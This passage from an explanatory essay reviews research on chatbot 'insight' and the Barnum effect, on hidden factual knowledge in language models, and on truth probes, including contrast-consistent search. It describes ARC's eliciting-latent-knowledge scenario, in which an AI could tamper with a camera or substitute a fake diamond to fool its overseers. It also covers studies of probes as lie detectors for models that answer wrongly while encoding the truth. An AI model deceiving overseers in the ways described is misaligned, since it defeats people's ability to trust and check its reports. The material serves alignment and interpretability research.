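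But sycophancy isn't the same as vagueness, and Bjarnason did not count Barnum statements in a model's answers before and after post-training, which would be the obvious test. Newer models also sometimes resist the user's framing of a problem, which a good psychic would avoid doing. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compares personalized answers from nine models with ordinary ones. In one set of comparisons, six of the nine offered more emotional validation when they personalized their answers, but eight were less likely to accept the user's framing.

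### Are chatbot answers "statistically generic"?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Bjarnason's comparison "Both damning and correct" in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?* The comparison depends heavily on the claim that a chatbot's answers seem specific but are "statistically generic", because the model produces a likely continuation of the user's text. This claim confuses two meanings of "likely". A psychic's guess is likely to be true of any client, whereas a chatbot's reply is likely given a particular input and may be false for nearly every other input.

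If a programmer pastes in 200 lines of code, a chatbot might reply that line 140 uses a variable before giving it a value. That reply may be a very likely continuation of the text, but it would be wrong about almost any other program. Whether a reply would also fit somebody else's input is therefore a better test of whether it is generic than how likely it is.

Code, proofs and facts that people can look up also leave less room for subjective validation. Whatever the user hopes, a program either runs or crashes, and a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. Bjarnason concludes that handing any kind of reasoning to a chatbot amounts to phoning a psychic, but this doesn't follow and no longer fits what the systems can do. The first stage of the comparison has also weakened. Early adopters may have selected themselves for their enthusiasm, but chatbots have since become an everyday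 tool.

Feedback on someone's work falls in between. "This is a strong draft with a distinctive voice, though some sections could be tighter" would suit most drafts, but a remark that the second chapter contradicts the fourth would not. The comparison works best for open questions about a person's character or future, where the user can judge the answer only by how it feels. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) attributes the appeal of fortune-telling by chatbot partly to the Barnum effect.

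### One answer, line by line

A single reply can mix specific and generic statements. In *How much of AI's recent success is due to the Forer Effect?* (2023), the post that gave Bjarnason the idea, Terence Eden examined what Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about the journalist Martin Bryant. One paragraph covered Bryant's work in technology and media and mentioned a tweet about aliens invading Earth. The next said that he sometimes made unfair generalizations and could be more open-minded. Eden invited readers to reread the second paragraph as if it were about them.

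The same sorting works on answers to the request "Tell me something about myself I don't know." Take an invented user, Maria, who has asked a chatbot to plan her training for a half-marathon, to rewrite a message to her sister three times, and to advise her on dropping a Spanish class. The reply might contain these sentences:

| Sentence in the reply | Type |
|---|---|
| "You went through three versions of the message to your sister." | Maria had already said this |
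| "You hold yourself to high standards and can be hard on yourself." | Fits almost anyone (a Barnum statement) |
| "You're easygoing, but you have firm limits when someone pushes too far." | Fits almost anyone (a rainbow ruse) |
| "Part of you is still waiting for permission." | Fits almost anyone, because nothing could count against it |
| "You ask for a plan when you're keen and for advice when you've already decided to quit." | Could be wrong, and Maria can check her old conversations |
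| "You'll give up the half-marathon if your running partner does." | Could be wrong, but nobody knows yet |

Because the last two sentences could be wrong, they are the only ones from which Maria could learn something new. The sentence about her sister, like the typed name on Forer's sketches, makes the reply look as if it is about her, which may make the next three sentences more believable. Forer thought people were more easily misled when they rated a whole sketch than when they judged each statement, which is a good reason to examine a reply sentence by sentence.

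The sentence about plans and advice uses only what Maria typed, but it might still surprise her if she had never connected those conversations. She would have to reread her conversations to find out whether the pattern is real, and the reply will probably feel just as insightful if she doesn't.

### Why an opaque source gains authority

Subjective validation explains why a reading feels accurate, but not why anyone would let it decide a moral question. The anthropologist Webb Keane and the law professor Scott Shapiro offer an explanation in *Why we should fear the AI godbot*, an article in The Spectator. "Godbots" are chatbots that people consult for moral or religious guidance, and some speak as Jesus or Krishna. Keane and Shapiro mean their argument to apply to chatbots generally.

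They start from the fact that nobody can usefully explain how a language model reached a particular answer, because a full account would be as long and complicated as the model. When a process nobody can explain produces surprising results, it seems like magic. The model also has no body and can draw on more information than any person could know, so it begins to resemble a god.

Keane and Shapiro compare treating chatbots as oracles with divination on the Indonesian island of Sumba. Traditionalists there read animal entrails or use methods similar to casting lots when they face troubling moral or political circumstances, but not for ordinary technical or farming questions. The traditionalists don't try to explain how divination works, and Keane and Shapiro think the mystery is part of its power.

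In an interview for the University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?*, Keane adds that chatbots give a single answer without expressing doubt, and that they hide the people behind it. Someone who gets advice from a friend can allow for the friend's history and interests. Advice from an algorithm seems objective, although it also comes from people. Keane's example is the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. Its results look solid because more than a million people played it, but the players were overwhelmingly men under 35 who liked computer games.

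Opacity can't be the whole explanation, because most people don't know how a calculator works and they don't treat it as a god. The Sumba example suggests that people must also have a question that matters a great deal and that they have no ordinary way to settle. Some of the details are also out of date, since chatbots with web search now provide links, and many will set out several options if asked.

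Keane insists that people who pride themselves on being rational are susceptible too. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, by Lee and colleagues, found no evidence that more analytic thinkers were less inclined to believe the fictitious AI predictions, though people who believed in the paranormal tended to believe them more. If opacity gave AI its authority, one might expect people who know more about AI to be less impressed, but the experiment found no significant effect of familiarity with AI. This is weak evidence, because the participants assessed their own familiarity.

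Keane and Shapiro want chatbots to show some of the evidence behind their answers and to speak in probabilities. A disclaimer alone might not achieve much. 18Forty describes work by the psychologist Gustav Kuhn, who told some people that a supposed psychic was a magician using tricks. Many of them still believed the performer had psychic powers. Evidence that people can inspect might do better, because they can use it to find mistakes.

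### Experiments on AI-written descriptions

Lee's predictions were fictitious. Other researchers have since had AI systems describe people from real data, and people tend to think the results are accurate. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users examined 215 inferences that a program had drawn from their chat histories and rated 77.2% of them accurate. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she read that she might be socially isolated.

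That percentage is almost the same as the share of astrology-book statements that Forer's students accepted, 78%, so a high rating alone cannot show that a description is insightful. The inferences may still have been better than a horoscope. Many were far more specific, and the program had chosen about half of the inferences because they were sensitive, while the participants had picked the others because they stood out.

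Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, compared personality scores estimated from chatbot conversations with scores from an ordinary questionnaire. The 33 participants had 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from which a model estimated their scores on five standard personality traits, and then took the questionnaire. They rated both sets of scores at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, even though the two methods gave significantly different average scores for agreeableness and extraversion.

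The scores from the two methods did correlate, at 0.38 to 0.58 depending on the trait. A text that fitted everyone equally well could not produce these correlations, because it would not distinguish one person from another. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring*, seven commercial models estimated the same traits from streams of thought and video diaries. Their estimates agreed with people's own reports about as well as, or better than, established benchmarks such as the judgments of people who know them. So models can pick up real information about personality, at least when researchers ask for scores.

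Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, tried to find things people had not realized about themselves. Their system recorded people's computer screens for at least four days, then combined small observations into claims about motives. It inferred that one man judged himself by external measures because he checked his Instagram likes, competitive coding rankings and his peers' salaries. He had known about each habit but had not connected them. Another participant thought a therapist would have needed several sessions to reach one of the system's conclusions.

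Nine people rated these insights against plain factual observations from an existing system, on a scale from −3 to 3. The insights scored much higher for revealing something important about the rater (1.17 against −0.37) and slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), though the latter difference was not statistically significant. Some of the insights were clearly wrong, so they were not all vague enough to fit anyone. A woman whom the system had observed only during spring break did not recognize herself in several. But Barnum statements would probably also seem to reveal more about a person than a factual observation such as "uses a timer website", so the comparison doesn't rule out the Forer effect.

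None of these studies included a generic description as a control. *Synthesizing Introspection*, from Eryk Salvaggio's newsletter Cybernetic Forests, contains an informal one. The artist Michelle Huang had given GPT-3, a model from 2020, extracts from her childhood journals and asked it to write as her younger self. Salvaggio used a version of her prompt without the journals and got a letter that looked much the same. A model's reply depends directly on its input, however short, so Salvaggio is wrong to argue that a few thousand words of journals could hardly matter next to the billions of words in the training data. The similarity of the letters is better evidence that the journals made little difference, but it comes from one trial of an old model.

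Skepticality's *A Collection of Strange Beliefs, Amusing Deceptions, and Dangerous Delusions* introduces a test that the psychologist Barry Beyerstein proposed for ruling out the Forer effect in personality readings. In a simple blind test of chatbots, researchers could have a model describe each of 20 people, remove any facts that the person had supplied, and ask everyone to pick their own description out of five. If everyone guessed, about four would succeed on average, and eight or more would succeed only about 3% of the time.

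The closest thing to this is a small part of *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024). Participants saw a profile of themselves as learners alongside its exact opposite and had to choose the true one. Fourteen of the 23 chose correctly, which is not significantly better than chance, but a test with so few people could easily miss a modest ability to tell the two apart.

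## Experiments on facts a model has stored but does not state

Answers to factual questions are easier to mark than descriptions of a person. Researchers can ask a model who makes a certain bus or wrote a certain novel, then check whether a model that answered wrongly had still stored the right answer. In these experiments, latent knowledge means stored facts of this sort. Several teams have found a good deal of it using quite different methods, and their results are the strongest evidence that the hiddenness claim is partly true.

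### Measuring hidden knowledge

One wrong answer is weak evidence about what a model has stored, because another random draw might have produced the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore looked at how a model scores many possible answers to the same question. They define its knowledge of the question, K, by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one:

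K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

K depends on where the scores come from. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or the probability of the word "True" when someone asks the model whether the answer is correct. An internal score can also use the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Gekhman and colleagues got their internal score from a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than any external score, by more than chance would explain.

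One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table gives scores from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, for two correct answers and three wrong ones. It omits a fourth wrong answer, Stellantis, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
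|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| **K** | | 2/6 | 3/6 | 6/6 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of generating them, "Volvo" beats "BMW Group" and "BMW engines" but loses to "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" loses to all three, so K is 2/6. Asking the model whether each answer is true gives 3/6, since a tie doesn't count as a win. The probe scores both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so K is 6/6. Its highest score was only 0.465, so it ranked the answers correctly without giving any of them a high score.

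Gekhman and colleagues ran this comparison on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product manufacturers, record labels and book authors. For each question they drew 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. They trained the probe on separate questions so that it could not learn the answers. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher K than every external score.

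On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. If the best external score had a K of 0.50, for example, a 40% gap would put the probe's at 0.70. The 40% average doesn't mean that models hide 40% of what they have stored.

For 9% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct, yet when the researchers added the correct answer, the probe scored it above every wrong one. The share was 7.2% when they also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. Someone who kept asking the model one of these questions in the same way would probably never get the correct answer.

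Other researchers doubt that finding most of this knowledge requires looking inside a model. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered YES every time, although half of the conclusions did not follow. But YES tended to outscore NO by more when the conclusion was valid. In a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the bigger gap about 89% of the time, while a probe ranked the two correctly about 96% of the time. Requiring a bigger gap before counting an answer as YES raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger model of the same family, the probe's advantage almost disappeared.

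This objection does not explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues measured, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which moving a cutoff does not change. Their results do give the objection some support, though. The probability of "True" was the best external score in every comparison, and it is the reason Llama's gap was so small. A model can often confirm an answer it would be unlikely to produce, but only if someone suggests the answer first.

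### Right answers among the runners-up

A simpler way to look for stored facts is to examine the tokens that a model nearly chose. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington State while giving a high probability to Olympia, the right answer. They found that on questions drawn from the database DBpedia, the right answer was Llama 3 8B's most probable token 17.2% of the time and among its five most probable tokens 57.9% of the time.

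The second figure probably overstates what the model has stored. Tao and colleagues counted a token as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer, so "Olympic" would count as "Olympia". In a more demanding test, their prompt let models reply "unsure", and they then blocked that reply so that the models had to give their next candidate. On the most popular DBpedia topics, this raised Llama 3 8B's rate of correct answers only from 9.8% to 13.6%. The rate for the larger Llama 3 70B about doubled, from 11.2% to 23.0%. So models sometimes reply "unsure" when their next candidate is correct, though far less often than the top-five figure suggests.

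In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue, much as hearing the first sound of a name can help someone remember it. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English factual questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. A random first token made the models less accurate.

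Sok and colleagues point out that the hint also gives information away. Someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing anything about those Games. To separate guessing from recall, they took questions on which the right start was not among the model's own leading candidates. They gave four of the models both the right start and a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned about the same probability. The models usually continued either start, but they continued the right one more confidently on 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with an expected 50% if they had no relevant information. This modest preference suggests that some of the corrected errors had been failures of recall, while other corrections were good guesses.

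### What larger models store and what they recall

All of these experiments used open models that researchers could run and inspect. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) devised a test that needs only a model's answers, so they could include GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which were among the strongest models at the time. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight answers to each question.

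To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, ending just before the answer. In one version the model had to complete the sentence, and in the other it had to answer a question placed after the passage. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either version were correct. They turned off extended reasoning for this test so that the model could not work out the answer from other facts.

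The recall test consisted of four ordinary questions, without the passage. Two gave the first item in the fact and asked for the second, and two did the reverse. A model counted as recalling the fact only if it got more than half of its answers right on each of the four questions. Models took the test both with and without extended reasoning.

The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Extended reasoning let models designed for it recover 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. Even then, the strongest models missed 11–12% of the facts. For example, such a model might store 96 facts out of 100, recall 66 directly and another 18 after reasoning, and fail to recall the other 12 stored facts.

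Part of the difference between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A model passes the storage test if it succeeds on either of two tasks, but it passes the recall test only if it answers all four questions correctly. People who ask a single question will therefore get correct answers more often than the headline figure suggests. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones about facts it had stored.

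However, the definitions can't explain why some facts were so much harder to recall than others. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. When the strongest models got obscure facts from this set wrong, they had usually stored them, although researchers had often assumed that such errors occur because models never stored the facts.

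Making a model bigger improved storage more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), failed to store 85% of the facts, while the largest, with 27 billion, failed to store 23%. As the models grew, more of their errors involved facts that they had stored but could not recall.

These results support a weaker version of the coverage claim. Developers are especially likely to train on Wikipedia, and Calderon and colleagues kept only facts with a single clear answer. A model that has stored nearly all of these facts may have stored much less of a local newspaper's archive or a specialist's field notes.

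### The reversal curse

Calderon and colleagues use the band Oasis to show how a model can store a fact and fail to recall it. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but answer wrongly when asked which famous band played their first gig there. This failure is called the reversal curse, after the 2023 paper *The Reversal Curse* by Berglund, Tong and colleagues.

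*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues made up some celebrities, so that no model could have read about them before, and trained a model on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they gave the model the description and asked for the name, it was no more likely to produce the right name than random words. Training on a sentence that begins with the name gives the model practice at predicting the description from the name, but not the name from the description.

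Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens, because many facts appear rarely in the training text. Models they trained on text in both normal and reverse order, with names and other chosen phrases kept intact, did far better on reversed questions.

Calderon and colleagues think the problem is recall. When they offered four possible answers to choose from, none of the 13 models did noticeably worse on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and nine did better. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions but cannot always use it. However, a model could also get these questions right without any link from the club to the band. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can start from the band and get to the club, which is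 the direction it learned, and then pick the option that fits. Extended reasoning cut the difference between GPT-5's scores in the two directions from 9 percentage points to 2, and it might help in the same way, by letting the model try one band after another.

On either explanation, it matters which half of a fact the user supplies. Wording seems to matter much less. Calderon and colleagues asked each question once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once in more natural wording, and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. They did not test the elaborate prompts that circulate online, so those might still have an effect.

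### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Reasoning helps with questions like the one about Oasis, which is odd because there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons why it helps, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first is that reasoning gives the model more computation before it answers. The researchers replaced its reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On one set of hard factual questions, its accuracy was 20.6% with reasoning turned off and 26.2% with this filler. On the same questions, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then made the results worse.

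The second is that recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to recall. The researchers listed the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

However, the model sometimes invents the related facts, so a long chain of plausible details doesn't guarantee that it has remembered something. The researchers checked the facts with web searches and found that the final answer was substantially more likely to be wrong when the reasoning contained an invented one.

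### Training models to recall more

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to make stored facts easier to recall. The model tries out answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small models for answering factual questions correctly and told them not to write out any reasoning. They then tested the models on other facts, excluding questions that overlapped with the training. The average relative gain in accuracy was about 27%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the Natural Questions benchmark rose from 30% to 46%.

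Since this training did not include the tested facts, the models must have improved by making better use of what they had already stored, or by guessing better. To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues took the questions that each model had originally got wrong and counted how often the right answer had come up in 128 samples. The retrained models got about 52% of these questions right when the right answer had come up 9 to 16 times, and 6–13% when it had never come up. Some of the right answers in this last group may be lucky guesses, but the original models usually produced the same answers when the researchers drew 256 samples. Training seems mainly to have raised the probability of right answers that had been possible but unlikely.

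On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, ordinary training on correct answers did nearly as well as the method. On the very difficult SimpleQA, no method produced a real gain, and Llama's score fell from 5.4% to 4.7%. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one.

Two other papers reach similar conclusions about models that do write out their reasoning. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that such models don't reason in the way that is best for recall unless prompted or trained to. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) objects that Ma and Hewitt did not rule out that their models had simply learned facts from the new training data. Its own experiment trained models on rare facts and tested them on common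 facts of other types. After training, the models could produce some common facts that nobody had been able to elicit from them before.

### Recovering a fact without the answer key

These experiments tested facts about things like buses, bands and books. The models had stored these facts, and the researchers could check the answers, because people had already published the facts. So we can't tell from the results whether a chatbot holds unstated truths about its user, as assumed in Morgan's prompt, or truths that nobody has yet written down.

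The researchers also had the right answers in advance, and some of their methods depended on this. When Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among the answers the models had produced, accuracy averaged 23.7%, up from 21.2% for the models' ordinary answers. When they added the right answer by hand wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%. About three-quarters of the total improvement therefore came from adding the right answers.

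Sok and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to do without the hint. They had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 different first characters for each answer and choose the result it was most confident in. For two-thirds of the questions, at least one result was correct. But the model was usually more confident in its own wrong answer, and the search helped little.

An ordinary user is in a worse position than these researchers. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk, gets a wrong name, tells it to think harder and gets "Oasis". The chatbot may have recovered a stored fact, but it could have given another wrong name with equal confidence, and a user who didn't already know the answer could not tell the difference.

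Seeing the model's probabilities would help somewhat, because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. But Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found many exceptions. They picked questions that three small models could answer consistently, then changed the prompts in harmless ways that led the models to get some wrong. In 9% to 43% of cases, a model was highly certain of its wrong answer even though it could give the right one. Extended reasoning is still worth using for a hard factual question, since it recovers many stored facts. To check whether it has done so in a particular case, the user needs a source other than the chatbot, which usually exists for facts that have already been published.

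## Experiments on whether a model's internal states mark what is true

A probe would be far more useful if it worked on questions that nobody has answered. If a model's activations marked statements as true or false in the same way on every subject, even when the model output something false, researchers could train a probe on easy statements and then use it on hard ones to find out what the model "really" believes. This is the most ambitious form of the hiddenness claim, because the latent knowledge could include conclusions that no text contains, as well as stored facts.

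### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explained why asking the model might not be enough. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and picks a series whose outcome looks good to people. The picture could look good even if the diamond had been replaced with a fake or the camera had been doctored. To predict the picture correctly, the AI must in some sense register the tampering, so the problem is how to make it report that.

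The obvious approach, training the AI to answer questions about easy cases where people know what happened, could produce either of two quite different systems. A "direct translator" puts the AI's own picture of events into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only where people are fooled, so the easy cases can't distinguish them. ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

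Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If a training method uses only a system's behavior and does not favor any of several equally capable systems, it cannot guarantee an honest one, even if all the feedback during training is correct. If the feedback contains mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, the result is worse, because the most capable system will reproduce them. The theorem rules out a guarantee but gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong. It also does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues list as future work.

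### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known attempt to look inside without an answer key is contrast-consistent search, or CCS, from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method has four steps:

1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
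2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't just detect which word comes last.
4. Train a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by making the following penalty as small as possible on average over many questions:

penalty = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

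The squared difference is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would let the probe answer 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss prevents this by penalizing the probe unless at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. Here are four possible outputs for the question about cats:

| Probe's output | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
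|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors "Yes" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rates both as true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Favors "No" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The penalty is the same whether the probe favors the right answer or the wrong one, so the method relied on Burns and colleagues' hypothesis that few other features of a model's activations would be as consistent as truth. The penalty also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". They scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, though they also described a possible way to determine this without labels.

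Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right an average of 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment for any general bias toward one answer. A probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions followed by wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result would be expected if a model's internal states mark what is true even when its answers are wrong.

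### A proof that any feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the penalty itself gives no reason to expect a probe to track truth. Any yes-or-no feature h of a question can define a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. For example, h could be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. With this example feature, the probe has no loss even though it answers "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?"

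The theorem shows that such probes exist, but training may not produce one, and a simple probe may not be able to express the feature. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features CCS picks up in practice, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

The first experiment used movie reviews, which a CCS probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative. With the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt, the probe did no better than chance at sorting the reviews. In many runs, it sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word instead. The next experiment replaced the random words with an opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again assigned at random. The probe then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

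In a subtler version, the task was to name the topic of a text. The prompt contained examples in which Alice answered correctly, except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. In nearly half of the runs, the probe gave wrong answers about companies, as Alice would have, but did well on other topics.

Farquhar and colleagues admit they don't know whether the probe was tracking a character's beliefs. In the movie experiment, it might have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. That explanation fits the company experiment less well, because there Alice hadn't given an opinion on the text in question.

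*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the assumption behind these failures. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, and CCS then relies on knowledge being the next most prominent one. Burns has suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be far too many to list. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth.

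### Why probes fail on new kinds of statement

Probes trained on labeled statements partly avoid this problem, and they did well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But they can also learn the wrong feature. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B with true and false statements about six subjects such as animals and cities. The probes then classified 81–83% of statements about science correctly. When the researchers negated the science statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun," accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Further training on the original science statements and on negated statements about companies raised it only to 53–60%.

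CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on simple statements and their negations. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and it had usually just learned to detect the negation.

More varied training data might fix the trouble with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann have a deeper objection. A probe learns to predict the labels, and many properties fit the labels as well as truth does, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks." To rule these out, researchers would need correctly labeled statements that separate them from truth, such as claims that textbooks get wrong. The probe is therefore hardest to check on questions where common opinion may be mistaken, which is where it would be most useful.

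Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that part of the trouble comes from which layer of the model researchers probe. Llama 3.1 8B processes text in a series of 32 layers. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", and these worked almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, the same probes misread sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", classifying true ones as false and false ones as true. By the middle layers, they handled both kinds of sentence well. The early probes seem to have mixed up truth with the form of the sentence. This can't be the whole explanation for Levinstein and Herrmann's results, though, because they used late layers, albeit in an older model and with a more complex kind of probe.

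Poulis and colleagues also found that asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct can help probes carry over to other simple facts. But probes trained on simple facts did much worse when checking a statement took several steps, as with "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. So there is a fair case for using truth probes on facts that a model can recall directly, if researchers choose the layer carefully. There is much less evidence that probes can read off an unwritten conclusion that would take many steps of reasoning.

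### When the probe and the answer disagree

When a probe gives the right answer and the model gives the wrong one, it does not necessarily mean that the model knows the truth and is lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In one example, a model gave a 70% probability to "yes" when asked if Sting is a police officer, while the probe correctly favored "no".

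Across three sets of questions, the probes were always more accurate than the models' answers, by between 0.7 and 20.6 percentage points. Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was:

- In confabulation, the model is wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- In heterogeneity, the probe and the model each do better on different questions.
- In what earlier researchers had called deception, the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong.

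Only one of the three sets had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probes also made many errors on that set. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, since they were less confident when likely to be wrong. The comparison also favored the probes because they had learned from labeled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on examples too, its answers beat the probe's on two of the three sets.

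They then took a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities. This average was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six comparisons. For GPT-J on science questions, its accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the model's own answers. If the probe had captured all the relevant information in the model, adding the model's less accurate answers shouldn't have helped. The probe and the model's own answers each seem to use some information that the other misses.

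### Recall without truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that many probes for false answers don't detect falsehood at all. A model that has learned nothing about a woman named Brenda Johnston may still say that she was born in Portland. A model that has learned a great deal about Barack Obama may say that he was born in Chicago, because the two names often appear together, although he was born in Honolulu. Both answers are wrong, but only the one about Obama draws on stored information about the person. (People can slip in the same way. The paper's own example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago, where he actually taught.)

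Cheang and colleagues separated the two types of error by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly, and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

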